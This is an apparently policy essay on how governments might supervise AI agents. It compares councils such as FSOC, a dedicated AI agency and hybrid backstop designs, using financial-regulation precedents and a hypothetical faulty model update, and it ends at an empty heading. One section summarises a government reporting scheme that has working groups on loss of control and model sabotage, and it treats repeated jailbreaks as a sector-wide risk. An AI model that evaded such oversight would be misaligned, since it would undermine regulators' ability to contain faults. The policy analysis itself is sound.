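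Some overlap between regulators is useful. Gersen compares it to an aircraft's second engine, which is worth its cost because both engines rarely fail at once. If two regulators each miss one dangerous fault in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one fault in 25.

Unlike engines, however, regulators react to each other. If each relies on the other and works less hard, so that each misses half the faults, together they will miss a quarter of them, more than a single diligent regulator would. Two regulators that use the same test for AI models would also tend to make the same mistakes, no matter how hard they worked.

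Marisam concludes that the drawbacks of this kind of redundancy generally outweigh its benefits, though he would let some duplication persist because removing all of it would be even worse. Freeman and Rossi are more favourable, noting that shared authority can combine different kinds of expertise, insure against one agency's failure and perhaps make it harder for an industry to capture its regulators.

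Banking gives some support to the case for overlap. Saguato (2022), in *Rethinking the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, argues that rigid but blurred boundaries between regulators before 2008 encouraged firms to exploit the differences between them. A lender could change its main supervisor by switching charters, even if it kept selling much the same products. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, suggest that giving several regulators power over the same banks might have worked better than asking them to coordinate, because a bank could not then have chosen to answer only to the weakest. AI companies could be tempted to choose their regulator in the same way if they could offer an agent as a financial product, a medical product or ordinary software.

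Overlap also imposes costs on companies. In *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025), Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova used the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, to measure how widely each topic was spread across agencies, then matched the topics to individual companies. Companies exposed to more fragmented regulation had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. Fragmentation also discouraged new firms from entering an industry and made small firms more likely to leave.

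The study attributes more of the burden to inconsistent requirements than to repeated ones. If that holds for AI, a model provider may spend far more when two regulators demand incompatible safeguards than when both accept the same test results. The study measures costs to firms, so it cannot show whether a second regulator prevents enough harm to justify those costs.

### The dispute procedure that nobody has used

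Section 119 of the Dodd-Frank Act allows FSOC's members to ask the council for a written recommendation when they disagree about who is responsible for a company, activity or product. Two-thirds of the voting members must approve the recommendation, and the agencies in dispute can ignore it. According to the Congressional Research Service, no agency has used the procedure.

The favourable explanation is that FSOC has helped its members cooperate well enough not to need the procedure. They meet regularly, and the same president usually appoints most of them. The procedure can also encourage agreement without being used. Marisam thinks that American agencies often settle disputes among themselves to keep the White House budget office or the Justice Department from doing it for them. But section 119 is a much weaker threat, since the losing agency does not have to comply.

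The other explanation is that agencies avoid the council, because bringing a dispute to it gives the Treasury Secretary and their other rivals a say in their powers but gets them no binding decision. Crypto assets fit this explanation better. The SEC and the CFTC disagreed for years over which tokens were securities and which were commodities, yet neither asked the council for a recommendation. The Congressional Research Service describes the growth of crypto without an overarching federal response as the latest example of the gaps that FSOC was created to prevent.

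Good relations among regulators may well explain why routine disagreements never reach the council, but avoiding conflict seems a better explanation for why serious ones don't. Regulators also coordinated less thoroughly than the lack of open conflict suggests. Freeman and Rossi cite a 2011 audit which found that seven of nine financial regulators had no written policies for coordinating their rules.

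Section 119 has two further weaknesses that an AI council should avoid. It covers only FSOC's members, so it could not have settled the court dispute between the CFTC and the federal energy regulator that the Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes. It also depends on an agency asking for help, which agencies may do when they both want a power but have no reason to do when they both want to avoid a problem. An AI council could address this second weakness by letting its own staff, or a company facing conflicting demands, start the procedure.

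### The asset managers

A more revealing dispute, outside section 119, was over whether large asset managers, which invest other people's money, should also come under the Federal Reserve's supervision. FSOC considered this after designating its first firms in 2013. That year, the Office of Financial Research published a study of how the industry might threaten financial stability. The SEC, which already regulated asset managers, invited public comments on the study, and the industry attacked it.

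In December 2014 FSOC asked for comments on the asset management industry's products and activities rather than on individual firms. It never designated an asset manager. The Congressional Research Service writes that the industry and, reportedly, the SEC "successfully batted down" the idea early.

The SEC had an obvious interest in keeping the Federal Reserve out of its jurisdiction, but it also had a reasonable argument. When a fund loses money, its investors bear most of the loss, not the company that manages it. The Dodd-Frank Act itself tells FSOC to consider the extent to which a company manages assets rather than owning them. Supporters of designation could reply that frightened investors may all withdraw at once and force funds to sell, which can damage markets even if the manager stays solvent.

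Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the resistance came from expertise and how much from self-interest. An AI council would often face the same difficulty, because the member who knows most about a sector is usually the one who would lose most if another body took over part of it. Independent staff could help by giving the other members a second assessment.

A committee with a power of direction could settle some of these disputes by ordering one regulator to act. But it can leave a gap where it lacks that power. For example, the Bank of England's committee could only make recommendations to The Pensions Regulator.

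### What happened when Congress merged the agencies

The US Department of Homeland Security is the most useful test of whether a new body can end such conflicts. Before Congress established it in 2002, more than forty federal agencies had a part in homeland security. Its creation was the largest reorganisation of the American government in fifty years, and Freeman and Rossi think it was politically possible only because of the sense of emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

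The merger shifted the boundaries between agencies but did not eliminate them. Freeman and Rossi report that disputes over drug trafficking continued between the new department and the Drug Enforcement Administration, which is part of the Justice Department. Government auditors concluded in 2009 that the arrangements could lead to duplicate investigations and endanger officers. Inside the department, disputes between agencies became disputes between divisions. This can be an improvement because one secretary can settle them, but outsiders may find them harder to see.

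Moving existing agencies into a new one can also draw resources away from their older duties. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) asks why President George W. Bush first opposed a homeland security department and then proposed a much larger one than its other supporters wanted. Its answer is partly that many of the agencies he moved, such as the Coast Guard, also had duties unrelated to terrorism. Giving them new security work without matching budgets forced them to take resources from those duties, which suited the administration's domestic policies. The paper argues that security suffered too. A president's motives are difficult to prove, but an AI agency that took over existing staff and duties could have the same budget problem.

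The comparison with the Department of Homeland Security is limited because the department mainly combined existing powers, while most proposals for an AI agency would create new ones. An AI agency might therefore avoid much of the disruption of a merger, but it would probably also leave the existing regulators in place, which would add boundaries between regulators. Even the 2008 financial crisis led to only modest consolidation in the United States. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen savings and loan associations, but did not merge the SEC with the CFTC.

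### Where an AI agency's boundary would lie

Suppose a hospital's ordering agent buys the wrong medicine. A model provider developed the model, a software company adapted it, and the hospital decided what the agent could buy without approval. An AI agency might blame the hospital's instructions, while the health regulator might blame the model. Both could be partly right, but each would have a reason to prefer the explanation that makes the other regulator responsible.

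Marisam calls such conflicts "blurred boundary disputes" and finds that new agencies, new laws and changes in an industry tend to trigger them. He expects most to end fairly soon, because presidents, Congress and the courts all press agencies to avoid duplication. That may be too optimistic for AI agents, whose abilities and uses could change again before regulators settle the previous dispute.

Freeman and Rossi prefer better coordination to merging agencies in most cases, and they match different tools to different problems:

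- Written agreements between agencies are quick to make and suit matters such as sharing staff and data. They are usually unenforceable, and many become outdated.
- A duty to consult brings in knowledge that the deciding agency lacks. It works better if that agency must reply in writing and if consultation begins before it has made up its mind.
- Joint rules take longer to write, but they suit cases where companies need one consistent requirement from several regulators.

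A duty to consult can give one regulator strong influence over another's decisions. Under the Endangered Species Act, American agencies must consult wildlife officials before taking major actions that might harm protected species. The officials' advice is not formally binding, but ignoring it is so legally risky that the advice can work almost like a veto. An AI agency could have a similar duty to consult health and financial regulators before ordering a provider to withdraw a model. In an emergency, the agency might have to act first and consult afterwards.

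These tools work less well when agencies are in serious conflict. Freeman and Rossi think someone above the agencies then has to step in, usually the President in the United States.

A self-regulatory organisation leaves a further gap because it oversees only its members. FINRA, for instance, oversees brokers but not investment advisers, although many firms do both. An organisation for frontier developers would leave out most of the companies that adapt models and nearly all those that use them. Sectoral regulators would still have to supervise the agents, and they might assume the organisation had already dealt with faults in the model.

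### The gap around model providers

The most important gap for AI agents follows from three premises:

1. Agents in many sectors depend on models from a few companies.
2. Sectoral regulators have power over the organisations that use those models, but seldom over the companies that provide them.
3. A council that only coordinates its members adds nothing to their legal powers.

If all three are true, such a council cannot compel a provider to fix a fault that affects every sector, however well its members cooperate.

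The first premise is partly a forecast, because no authority has reliable figures for the whole economy. Open-weight models could weaken the premise by giving users more choice. They could also make the dependence harder to detect, because thousands of organisations can run copies of one popular model without the developer knowing who they are.

The second premise has exceptions. The EU's AI Office has direct power over providers of general-purpose models. The US Commerce Department's use of export controls in June 2026 is another exception. The Bank Service Company Act also lets US federal bank regulators examine some of the companies that perform services for banks. But these powers are uneven even within finance. The US credit union regulator lost a similar power at the end of 2001, and FSOC has asked Congress in its annual reports to restore it.

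The third premise is true of a council in its simplest form. Its members' strongest alternative is to act through the provider's customers. Bank, hospital and energy regulators could all bar the organisations they supervise from using a model until its provider met the same conditions. The provider would find it hard to ignore the loss of three large markets. But each regulator would need the power to impose such a ban and would have to be willing to disrupt its own sector, and the provider could still sell to everyone else.

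A council can also do a great deal without authority over the model's provider. Its members could require backup models, limit what agents may do without approval and make organisations practise working without agents. These measures reduce the damage when a model fails, but they do not correct the model, and a backup may share its weakness.

So the argument shows that a body other than the council must have power over the providers, not that a council would be useless. An agency with only that power would leave the opposite gap, because it could require a developer to fix a model but could not make a hospital keep enough staff to order medicines by hand.

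### Britain's regime for critical third parties

Britain has tried to close the gap for finance by extending its regulators' powers to important suppliers. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the services the supplier provides to financial firms. Their rules took effect on 1 January 2025.

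A designated company must identify what its most important services depend on, test whether those services could survive severe disruption, and report serious incidents. The regulators can demand information from the company, give it directions, and restrict or prohibit its services to financial firms.

This precedent is useful because it contradicts the second premise in one sector. Parliament gave existing regulators a limited power over the services that matter to them, without having to create an AI agency or bring suppliers fully within financial regulation. The three authorities' powers overlap, but they have a legal duty to coordinate, so a supplier should not face three unrelated sets of demands.

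The first difficulty has been getting the Treasury to use its power to designate companies. In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the Treasury had not designated any. The committee wanted it to designate major AI and cloud suppliers. Regulators can recommend a company, but only the Treasury can designate one, so a government trying to attract technology investment can delay the whole process.

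The regime's rules are mainly about keeping services running, so they suit an outage or a cyberattack that stops many banks' agents at once. They are less suited to a model that runs without interruption but gives every bank the same bad advice. They would probably not cover a developer whose open-weight model banks download and run themselves, because the developer may not be providing the banks with a continuing service.

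It is also limited to the financial sector. The regulators can act on a supplier's services to banks and insurers, but not on the same model's use in hospitals or power companies. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, proposed letting regulators of essential services such as energy and health designate critical suppliers as well, but it is about the security of networks and information systems, not agents' decisions. If each regulator used its power separately, a large model provider could eventually answer to a dozen supervisors, none of them responsible for finding out what would happen if its model failed in every sector at once.

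## Which form acts sooner?

If a model failed in every sector at once, a supervisor's powers would help only if it could use them in time. A government has to set up the supervisor, which then has to adopt rules to prevent failures and respond once a failure is under way. A supervisor that is quick at one of these stages may be slow at another.

### Setting up the body

A council should be able to start sooner than an agency, because its members already exist. The Dodd-Frank Act provides a fairly direct test, since it created both FSOC and a dedicated agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in July 2010. FSOC first met that October, and the bureau opened the following July. But both made their first binding decisions about particular companies in the same month, July 2012. FSOC designated the eight market utilities, and the bureau ordered Capital One to repay customers it had misled.

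| Body | Proposed | Law passed | First binding decision | Time from law to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 2007 | July 2010 | July 2012, order against Capital One | 2 years |
| FSOC | 2009 | July 2010 | July 2012, designation of market utilities | 2 years |
| Bank of England's committee | 2010 | December 2012 | July 2015, direction on the leverage ratio | About 2½ years |
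| UK Digital Markets Unit | March 2019 | May 2024 | October 2025, designation of Google | 1 year 5 months |

The bureau had the advantage of inheriting powers and staff from existing regulators. But the Senate would not confirm a director, and the bureau could not use all its new powers until President Obama appointed one without Senate confirmation in January 2012.

The Digital Markets Unit, part of Britain's competition authority, oversees the largest technology companies. It opened in April 2021 but waited three years for Parliament to pass the law that gave it powers. The authority designated Google six and a half years after the unit was proposed, and most of that time passed before there was a law. Even that designation only allowed the authority to impose requirements later. A council would face the same wait for legislation if it needed new binding powers.

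A disaster can shorten the wait for a new agency. After the September 11 attacks, President Bush proposed the Department of Homeland Security in June 2002, signed the law creating it in November and moved most of its component agencies into it the following March. But those agencies already had their powers. The quickest option is to use a department that already has a suitable power, as the US government did with the Commerce Department in June 2026.

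A council's head start is therefore real if its job is to share information, and much smaller if it is supposed to give orders.

### Adopting a preventive rule

Preventive rules cost firms money now, while their benefit is a crisis that doesn't happen, so regulators tend to put them off. Economists disagree about whether a council reduces this delay, and Brei and Gadanecz (2025) set out both sides in *Interagency Coordination Bodies and the Speed of Prudential Policy Responses*. Members can press a reluctant regulator to act, but a council can also make it harder to see which member failed to act.

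The most relevant evidence on prevention concerns the countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital that banks build up in good times. *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Edge and Liang, 2020) compared its use in 54 countries between 2015 and 2019. Most of the countries had a financial stability committee, a term that covers both councils like FSOC and the Bank of England's committee. Edge and Liang estimated the probability that a country's buffer was above zero in a given year, allowing for credit growth, the state of the economy and the cost of the 2008 crisis.

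They counted a committee among the strongest if it had a basis in law, a chair, a voting process and some means of getting action. For most of the 13 committees in this group, that meant comply-or-explain powers. The weakest were mostly informal and seldom voted. The difference was large, and so was the effect of size:

| Type of committee | Two member agencies | Average number of agencies | Five member agencies |
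|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 50% | 21% | 12% |
| Weakest | 18% | 7% | 3% |

Countries with strong committees also reacted more to high credit growth. When growth was well above average for two years in a row, the probability rose from 21% to 50% with a strong committee, but only from 7% to 18% with a weak one.

The result on committee size comes closest to comparing a council with an agency. Countries whose committees had more than three members were less likely to use the buffer than countries with a single authority in charge. That authority was nearly always the central bank, so the result offers little evidence about new agencies. The committees in the study had two to nine members, and a council for AI agents would probably need more.

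Another result favours new bodies over old ones. The probability was 45% to 50% where the committee or the finance ministry set the buffer, or where the committee formally advised on it, compared with 13% to 18% where the central bank or bank regulator was responsible. Edge and Liang suggest that bodies with no previous role in bank capital had to create a regular procedure for reviewing the danger. That is plausible, though only six countries gave the decision itself to a committee or the government.

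These are still correlations. A country badly hurt in 2008 might both build a strong committee and use its buffer, without one causing the other. Controlling for the cost of the crisis partly solves this problem, but nobody can measure a government's determination directly. Two facts make a causal effect somewhat more believable. The countries with the strongest and weakest committees had similar wealth and rule of law. And in earlier work, Edge and Liang found that governments had put relatively little weight on the ability to act when they designed these bodies, so a strong committee was probably not just a sign of a government eager to intervene.

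The estimates are also fragile. When Britain and France, whose committees set the buffer themselves, are excluded, the effect of a strong committee shrinks and has only borderline statistical significance. The published version, Edge and Liang (2022), *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, keeps the conclusion about strong committees, but its abstract does not mention the number of agencies. The finding about committee strength probably deserves more weight than the finding about the number of agencies.

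An earlier study for the International Monetary Fund, *The Macroprudential Framework* (Lim, Krznar and colleagues, 2013), measured response times directly. It found that, across 39 countries, authorities used their tools sooner where the central bank had an important role. This too is a correlation. Edge and Liang point out that it reflects the institutions of 2011, before many of today's committees existed, and that the sample is weighted towards emerging economies. The finding is also hard to apply to AI, which has no equivalent of a central bank.

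A newer study looks at how quickly countries loosened rules during the pandemic, rather than how quickly they tightened them. Brei and Gadanecz timed 100 measures that 56 countries took to relieve banks between January and October 2020, counting from each country's first restrictions on daily life. Countries with a council eased the rules for individual banks about 20 days sooner than the 13 countries without one, after allowing for differences such as income and hospital capacity. After 100 days, the estimated probability that a country had eased these rules was 44% with a council and 27% without one. The effect was larger for councils that could only share information and coordinate than for those with stronger powers.

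Councils did less well with system-wide buffers. Countries with a council first released these buffers about 15 days later than those without one, although the delay disappeared once Brei and Gadanecz included follow-up measures. One possible explanation is that coordination helps when several authorities each have something to change but slows action when only one decision is needed.

Brei and Gadanecz calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter seven times as much as the measured ones to explain away the 20 days. But the measured differences explain only about 14% of the variation in first responses, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. They also count Britain as a country without a council, while Edge and Liang place its committee among the strongest. Neither study can therefore show whether a committee with a power of direction is faster than an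 ordinary council.

The evidence on tightening is more relevant to AI agents, because a supervisor would usually be asking firms to give something up. That evidence favours a body with few members and a formal process for making decisions, which a dedicated agency would have. But a large council might still do better than an informal one if it had voting rules and regulators had to answer its requests.

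### A faulty update

No study has measured how quickly either form responds to a failure of AI agents, so the comparison here uses a hypothetical case. Suppose that at nine on a Monday morning a company updates a model that agents in many sectors use. Because of a fault, the agents mistake completed actions for failed ones and repeat them. Purchasing agents reorder the same goods, payment agents pay the same bills again, and hospital scheduling agents book the same patients several times, leaving no slots for others.

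We assume that each supervisor covers all three sectors and otherwise has the powers of the financial body it is modeled on. We also assume that complaints reach regulators by noon and that the provider will undo the update once it accepts that there is a fault.

The best precedent is CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then the update had crashed about 8.5 million machines, many of which needed repair by hand. In the hypothetical case, no regulator would have received a complaint 78 minutes in.

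Under a council like FSOC, bank supervisors would hear about the duplicate payments and the health regulator about the hospital bookings. Someone would have to connect the two, which might take until evening. The Treasury Secretary or a majority of the members could then call a meeting.

The council's usual procedure for designating a firm would be far too slow. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the firm has 30 days to ask for a hearing, the council has 30 days to schedule it, and a decision can take another 60. In an emergency, the council can skip these steps if it tells the firm within 24 hours. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must agree, and the council cannot delegate the decision, according to the rule published by LegalFix. FSOC has a similar emergency power over payment systems that pose an immediate threat.

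The law would therefore allow a designation on the first day, but designation does not switch off any agents, and the model provider is not a financial firm. The Federal Reserve could make a very large bank stop an activity if two-thirds of the council agreed that the bank was a grave threat to stability. Even then, the bank would have 30 days to request a hearing, according to PolicyRisk.

In practice, the council's members would act separately. A precedent is from March 2023, when the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank two days after it failed, using powers that did not depend on FSOC. Bank supervisors could press banks to suspend their payment agents within a day or so. It is an assumption that a health regulator could press hospitals to suspend their agents as quickly.

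A designated firm has 30 days to challenge the decision in court. MetLife won its case, but only 15 months after its designation. A market utility, by contrast, can appeal to the council but cannot take a failed appeal to court, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Under **a board like the ESRB**, national authorities would report the problem through the alert system for cyber incidents, if they treated it as one. The chair or a third of the voting members could call an extraordinary meeting, and a recommendation would need two-thirds of the votes cast. Recommendations would not be binding, so nobody would need to challenge them. The ESRB's record in the pandemic is not encouraging, because it recommended limits on banks' dividends in late May 2020, two months after the ECB had done so for the banks it supervises. A board might still be useful afterwards, for example in getting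 countries to agree on when agents could safely restart.

A committee like the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can realistically decide within hours. Under *Schedule 2A Financial Policy Committee* (1998), six voting members are enough for a meeting, and the committee can let others take part remotely. It can also decide without meeting if a majority of the voting members agree in writing. In the 2022 pension-fund crisis, for instance, the committee recommended action on the same day that the Bank announced it would buy gilts.

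A binding direction would take longer, because the Treasury would first have to make an emergency order. The committee could then direct the regulators to have firms suspend the affected agents, though without a deadline. Two or three days from start to finish seems a fair guess. The regulators would have to comply, but a firm could ask a court to review their actions.

**A dedicated agency.** If the law required providers to report serious incidents within hours and let the agency's head order them to undo an update, the agency could act on the first afternoon without calling a meeting. If a commission led the agency, its members would have to vote. The self-regulatory organisation that Thomas proposes would add another step, because the government supervisor would have to suspend the model.

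The provider could challenge the order in court, and a judge might suspend it. An AI law could limit that delay by setting a deadline for the court to rule. When the Treasury Secretary, who chairs FSOC, asks a court to approve the receivership of a failing financial company, the request is granted automatically if the court has not ruled within 24 hours. A similar deadline for AI would give a judge very little time to understand a technical dispute.

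| Form | Who can start the process | Agreement needed | Earliest order to stop or correct the agents | What the timing rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Treasury Secretary or a majority of members | Seven of ten votes, including the Secretary's | About a day, from individual members | Law for the vote, partial precedent in 2023 for members' action |
| European-style board | Chair or a third of voting members | Two-thirds of votes cast | None from the board | Law |
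| Committee with a power of direction | Governor | Consensus or a majority vote | Two or three days | Law for the procedure, precedent for a same-day decision, assumption for the rest |
| Dedicated agency | Its head | None, if one person leads it | A few hours | Assumption, with the Commerce Department's action in 2026 as a partial precedent |

The agency would act sooner on these assumptions, but its lead may not matter much if the provider cooperates. Under either form, a cooperative provider would probably undo the update as soon as a few large customers proved that something was wrong. Most of the remaining work would be recovering payments and rebuilding hospital schedules, which sectoral regulators understand better than an AI agency does.

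### If the provider refuses

Now suppose the provider blames its customers' software and will not undo the update. The agency's lead would matter much more, because it is the only one of the four that could order the provider to act. The others would have to get thousands of banks, retailers and hospitals to switch off their agents one by one. The committee would probably come second, because its regulators could not decline to act. The council would depend on each member's willingness to act, and the European-style board would still come last.

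The ranking changes again if the provider is abroad and ignores the agency, or if the model is open-weight and customers run their own copies. An order to the provider would achieve little, and the regulators with power over the customers would act first. A council whose members acted on the first day could then be quicker than the committee, which would need its emergency order before it could compel anyone.

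A refusal would also delay detection. The agency's speed depends on the provider reporting the incident, and a company that denies the fault would not report one. Customer complaints would then be the first warning, and sectoral regulators would probably receive most of them.

### The cost of acting fast and wrongly

The provider might be right. If the fault lay in software that connects the agents to banks, undoing the update would not help, and it could do harm if the update had closed a security hole. Switching off the agents would stop the duplicate payments but also the legitimate ones, and hospitals would need staff to book patients by hand.

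Simple arithmetic shows how speed and caution are related. Let p be the probability that the model is at fault, H the cost of a needless shutdown, L the cost of each hour that a real fault continues, and t the number of hours until officials can decide again with better evidence. If the fault is real, a shutdown costs the same now or later, so shutting down at once is worthwhile when

p > H / (H + L × t).

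Suppose a needless shutdown costs £30 million and a real fault costs £5 million an hour. An agency that can check the evidence and decide again in two hours should act at once only if it is at least 75% sure the fault is real. A council that cannot meet again for 24 hours should act if it is at least 20% sure. The agency can wait for stronger evidence because a real fault does less damage in two hours than in 24. But its head may not use the time to check the evidence, especially under pressure from hospitals.

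A vote offers some protection against a hasty decision. If each of ten members had an independent 20% chance of wrongly supporting a shutdown, the chance that at least seven would do so would be less than 0.1%. But in the first hours of a failure, all ten would probably read the same incomplete reports, so their mistakes would not be independent and the protection would be much weaker.

Making orders easy to undo may be more useful. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Bank's committee can revoke a direction at any time by giving notice, whereas FSOC needs a two-thirds vote to remove a designation. The British government's emergency orders also lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them. That would be far too long for a shutdown of hospital agents, where an expiry time of a day or two would make more sense.

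Even the fastest supervisor will be unable to undo some damage, which is why Nagaraj and Lee favour limits set in advance. A bank can usually recover a duplicate payment, but a patient who misses an urgent operation may not be able to wait for another. In such cases, what matters is how soon a supervisor adopts preventive rules, such as requiring providers to try each update on a small share of agents first.

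## Can a council and an agency be combined?

To require staged updates, a regulator needs power over model providers, which a council usually lacks. An AI agency could have that power but would usually have none over hospitals and other users of agents, so a government might consider combining the two.

### Three mixed designs

The three designs below draw on American law and published proposals. The EU's split between its AI Office and national authorities resembles divided supervision, but no government has built any of these designs to deal with interacting agents.

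| | Directing council | Divided supervision | Council with a lead agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Heads of sectoral regulators and a few AI experts, with permanent staff | An AI agency under one head, with sectoral regulators outside it | Heads of sectoral regulators and of an AI agency, which leads |
| Voting rule | Two-thirds, to direct a member | None: the agency's head decides after consulting the regulators affected | A majority, without the member concerned |
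| Trigger | A member gives an inadequate answer to a warning, or none within 60 days | An incident report, or a sectoral regulator's written request | A member neither acts on a recommendation within 60 days nor offers an acceptable plan |
| Whom it binds | The member, which must then bind its firms | Model providers, while sectoral regulators bind the users of agents | Firms in the member's sector |
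| Who can appeal | Firms, in court, against the member's rule | Providers, in court | Firms, in court, as if the member had made the order |

FSOC's power to make the SEC or the CFTC adopt stricter standards for a market utility is a small precedent for the directing council. Under the U.S. Code, the agency first has 60 days to defend its standards or say what it will change. An AI council would need a similar power over all its members. It would not have to wait for a finance ministry to prescribe the measure, as the Bank of England's committee does under section 9H.

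Under divided supervision, the agency would handle faults in models, and sectoral regulators would handle how organisations use agents. If the health regulator saw ordering agents in many hospitals make the same mistake, it could ask the agency for a rule on that fault. The agency would have to propose a rule by a deadline or refuse in writing.

Deposit insurance is the model for the council with a lead agency. Section 8(t) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) recommend enforcement action to a bank's main regulator. If the regulator neither acts within 60 days nor offers an acceptable plan, the FDIC's board can vote to take the action itself. The board must first find grounds to act, such as that the bank is unsound or that its conduct threatens the insurance fund. The FDIC then has the same powers over the bank as the main regulator.

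An AI version would need a faster procedure for emergencies. The U.S. Code's *Examination of and enforcement actions against designated financial market utilities* has one for payment and clearing systems. If a system poses an imminent risk of substantial harm, the Federal Reserve can act in place of the system's regulator once a majority of FSOC agrees. But a lead agency that can use only its members' powers still cannot give orders to a model provider. It would also need its own power over providers, which would in effect add a backstop to divided supervision.

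### Saguato's two reforms for FSOC

Saguato blames FSOC's swings between activity and inactivity on its leadership, and proposes two alternatives. The more modest one would make the chair of the Federal Reserve a co-chair alongside the Treasury Secretary. Either could call a meeting, and a designation would need the vote of only one of them, so the Secretary could no longer block it alone. All the commissioners of agencies such as the SEC would also join the council. Each agency would keep a single vote, decided by a majority of its commissioners, so the vote would represent the agency and not just its chair.

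The bolder alternative would replace FSOC with a Systemic Risk Board inside the Federal Reserve. The board would choose a lead regulator for each systemically important firm or activity and settle disputes over jurisdiction. If the regulators in charge did not act, the Federal Reserve would step in as "regulator of last resort".

Both reforms need an act of Congress. Saguato still prefers them to a stand-alone agency, which he thinks would require more political capital and create conflicts with existing regulators.

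The Systemic Risk Board is close to a council with a lead agency, but it depends on an institution that already has staff, money and authority across much of finance, and AI has no such institution. A co-chair would also bring less stability to an AI council than to the Systemic Risk Board. Saguato relies on the Federal Reserve chair's legal protection against dismissal, which the head of a new AI agency would probably lack after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

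### How backstops have worked

Thomas wants an AI supervisor to be able to demand a rule, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can, and to amend one, as the SEC can. FERC's dealings with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) show why demanding a rule may not be enough.

In 2007 FERC told NERC to make grid companies identify the component that limits each critical facility's capacity, and how much capacity would rise without that limit. A draft won 70% of the weighted industry vote in November 2008, but objections forced a second ballot, in which support fell to 57%, below the required two-thirds. NERC started again with a draft that left out the disputed requirement. Three years after its original demand, FERC told NERC in *Order Directing NERC to Propose Modification of Electric Reliability Organization Rules* (2010) to change a voting process that let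 the industry block a federal demand. With the SEC's power, FERC could have added the requirement itself.

A regulator's demand works better when the recipient already agrees with it. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to propose standards for connecting data centres and similar loads to the grid. NERC had already planned to file by that date, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give. An AI supervisor could likewise turn a developer's promise into an obligation with little political opposition.

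The FDIC's backstop failed in a much harder case, Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history. *The Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* (Rymer, 2010), by the FDIC's inspector general, reports that both the FDIC and the bank's main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, identified the risky lending that eventually brought the bank down. The FDIC's internal ratings began to reflect concern in 2004, but the thrift regulator kept rating the bank "fundamentally sound" until 2008.

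In 2006 the thrift regulator refused to let the FDIC take part in its examinations, then relented after about two months. In 2007 and 2008 it would not let FDIC examiners see the bank's home loan files. The regulator relied on an agreement between the agencies meant to spare banks duplicate examinations. The agreement required the FDIC to show that a bank was already in some trouble before looking more closely.

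By July 2008 the FDIC believed the bank needed another $5 billion in capital. It briefly considered using section 8(t), but the procedure was cumbersome, and the thrift regulator's director sat on the board that would have to vote. The FDIC tried persuasion instead. The thrift regulator lowered its rating on 18 September, and the bank failed a week later. If the FDIC had sent a formal recommendation at the end of July, the 60 days would have run out after the bank failed.

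A better backstop might not have saved the bank. Until 2008 the FDIC accepted the thrift regulator's ratings because the loans had not yet caused losses. A lead agency could make the same mistake with AI agents that are still working well.

### Mehta's reporting system and automatic safeguards

A supervisor also needs a way to get warnings to someone who can act on them. In Mehta's scheme, AI companies' own testers, independent researchers and government evaluators report dangerous findings to a government coordinator. The coordinator sorts the reports by severity and passes each to one of four working groups, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group has plans agreed in advance, such as isolating a system from the network.

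The coordinator also looks for connections. If the same type of jailbreak works against two companies' systems within one reporting period, the coordinator treats this as a possible risk to the whole sector.

Safeguards then tighten as measured risk rises. Mehta adds two measures to effective compute-at-risk: the hours that experts have spent trying to break a model, and a score for how reliably the model behaves safely under pressure. His worked example is a research agent built on a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train:

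- With best estimates of 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, its compute-at-risk is about 3.2 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the coordinator uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. The result is 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the agent in the strictest tier.
- Experts have tested it for 1,680 hours. After discounts for testers who work for the company or have limited access, only 588 hours count towards a minimum of 1,000.
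- Its safety score is 0.62, against a minimum of 0.75.

The company must therefore stop the agent from changing production software until an independent audit is complete, and it cannot give the agent more users or tools. Mehta would also tighten requirements across the sector when capabilities advance unusually fast. A dangerous test result could trigger stricter controls at once.

The thresholds in the example are illustrative, but the rule on partial disclosure is good because it gives companies a reason to reveal more. The scheme is less suited to interacting agents. It covers systems that AI companies use internally, so a council would have to add working groups for sectors such as health and payments. The three measures also apply to one model at a time, so they could miss a mistake that many agents share. The coordinator's search for connections might catch it, but Mehta concedes that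 the measurements needed for that search do not yet exist.

Much of the scheme could start as a voluntary pilot. Companies could report incidents, publish their scores and join exercises, while officials set up the working groups under their existing authority to convene experts and develop standards. Compulsory reporting, binding safeguards and penalties for false reports would need new laws. Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive reports and the department's AI testing centre evaluate them, but neither can currently compel companies to report AI incidents.

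### Would the combinations work?

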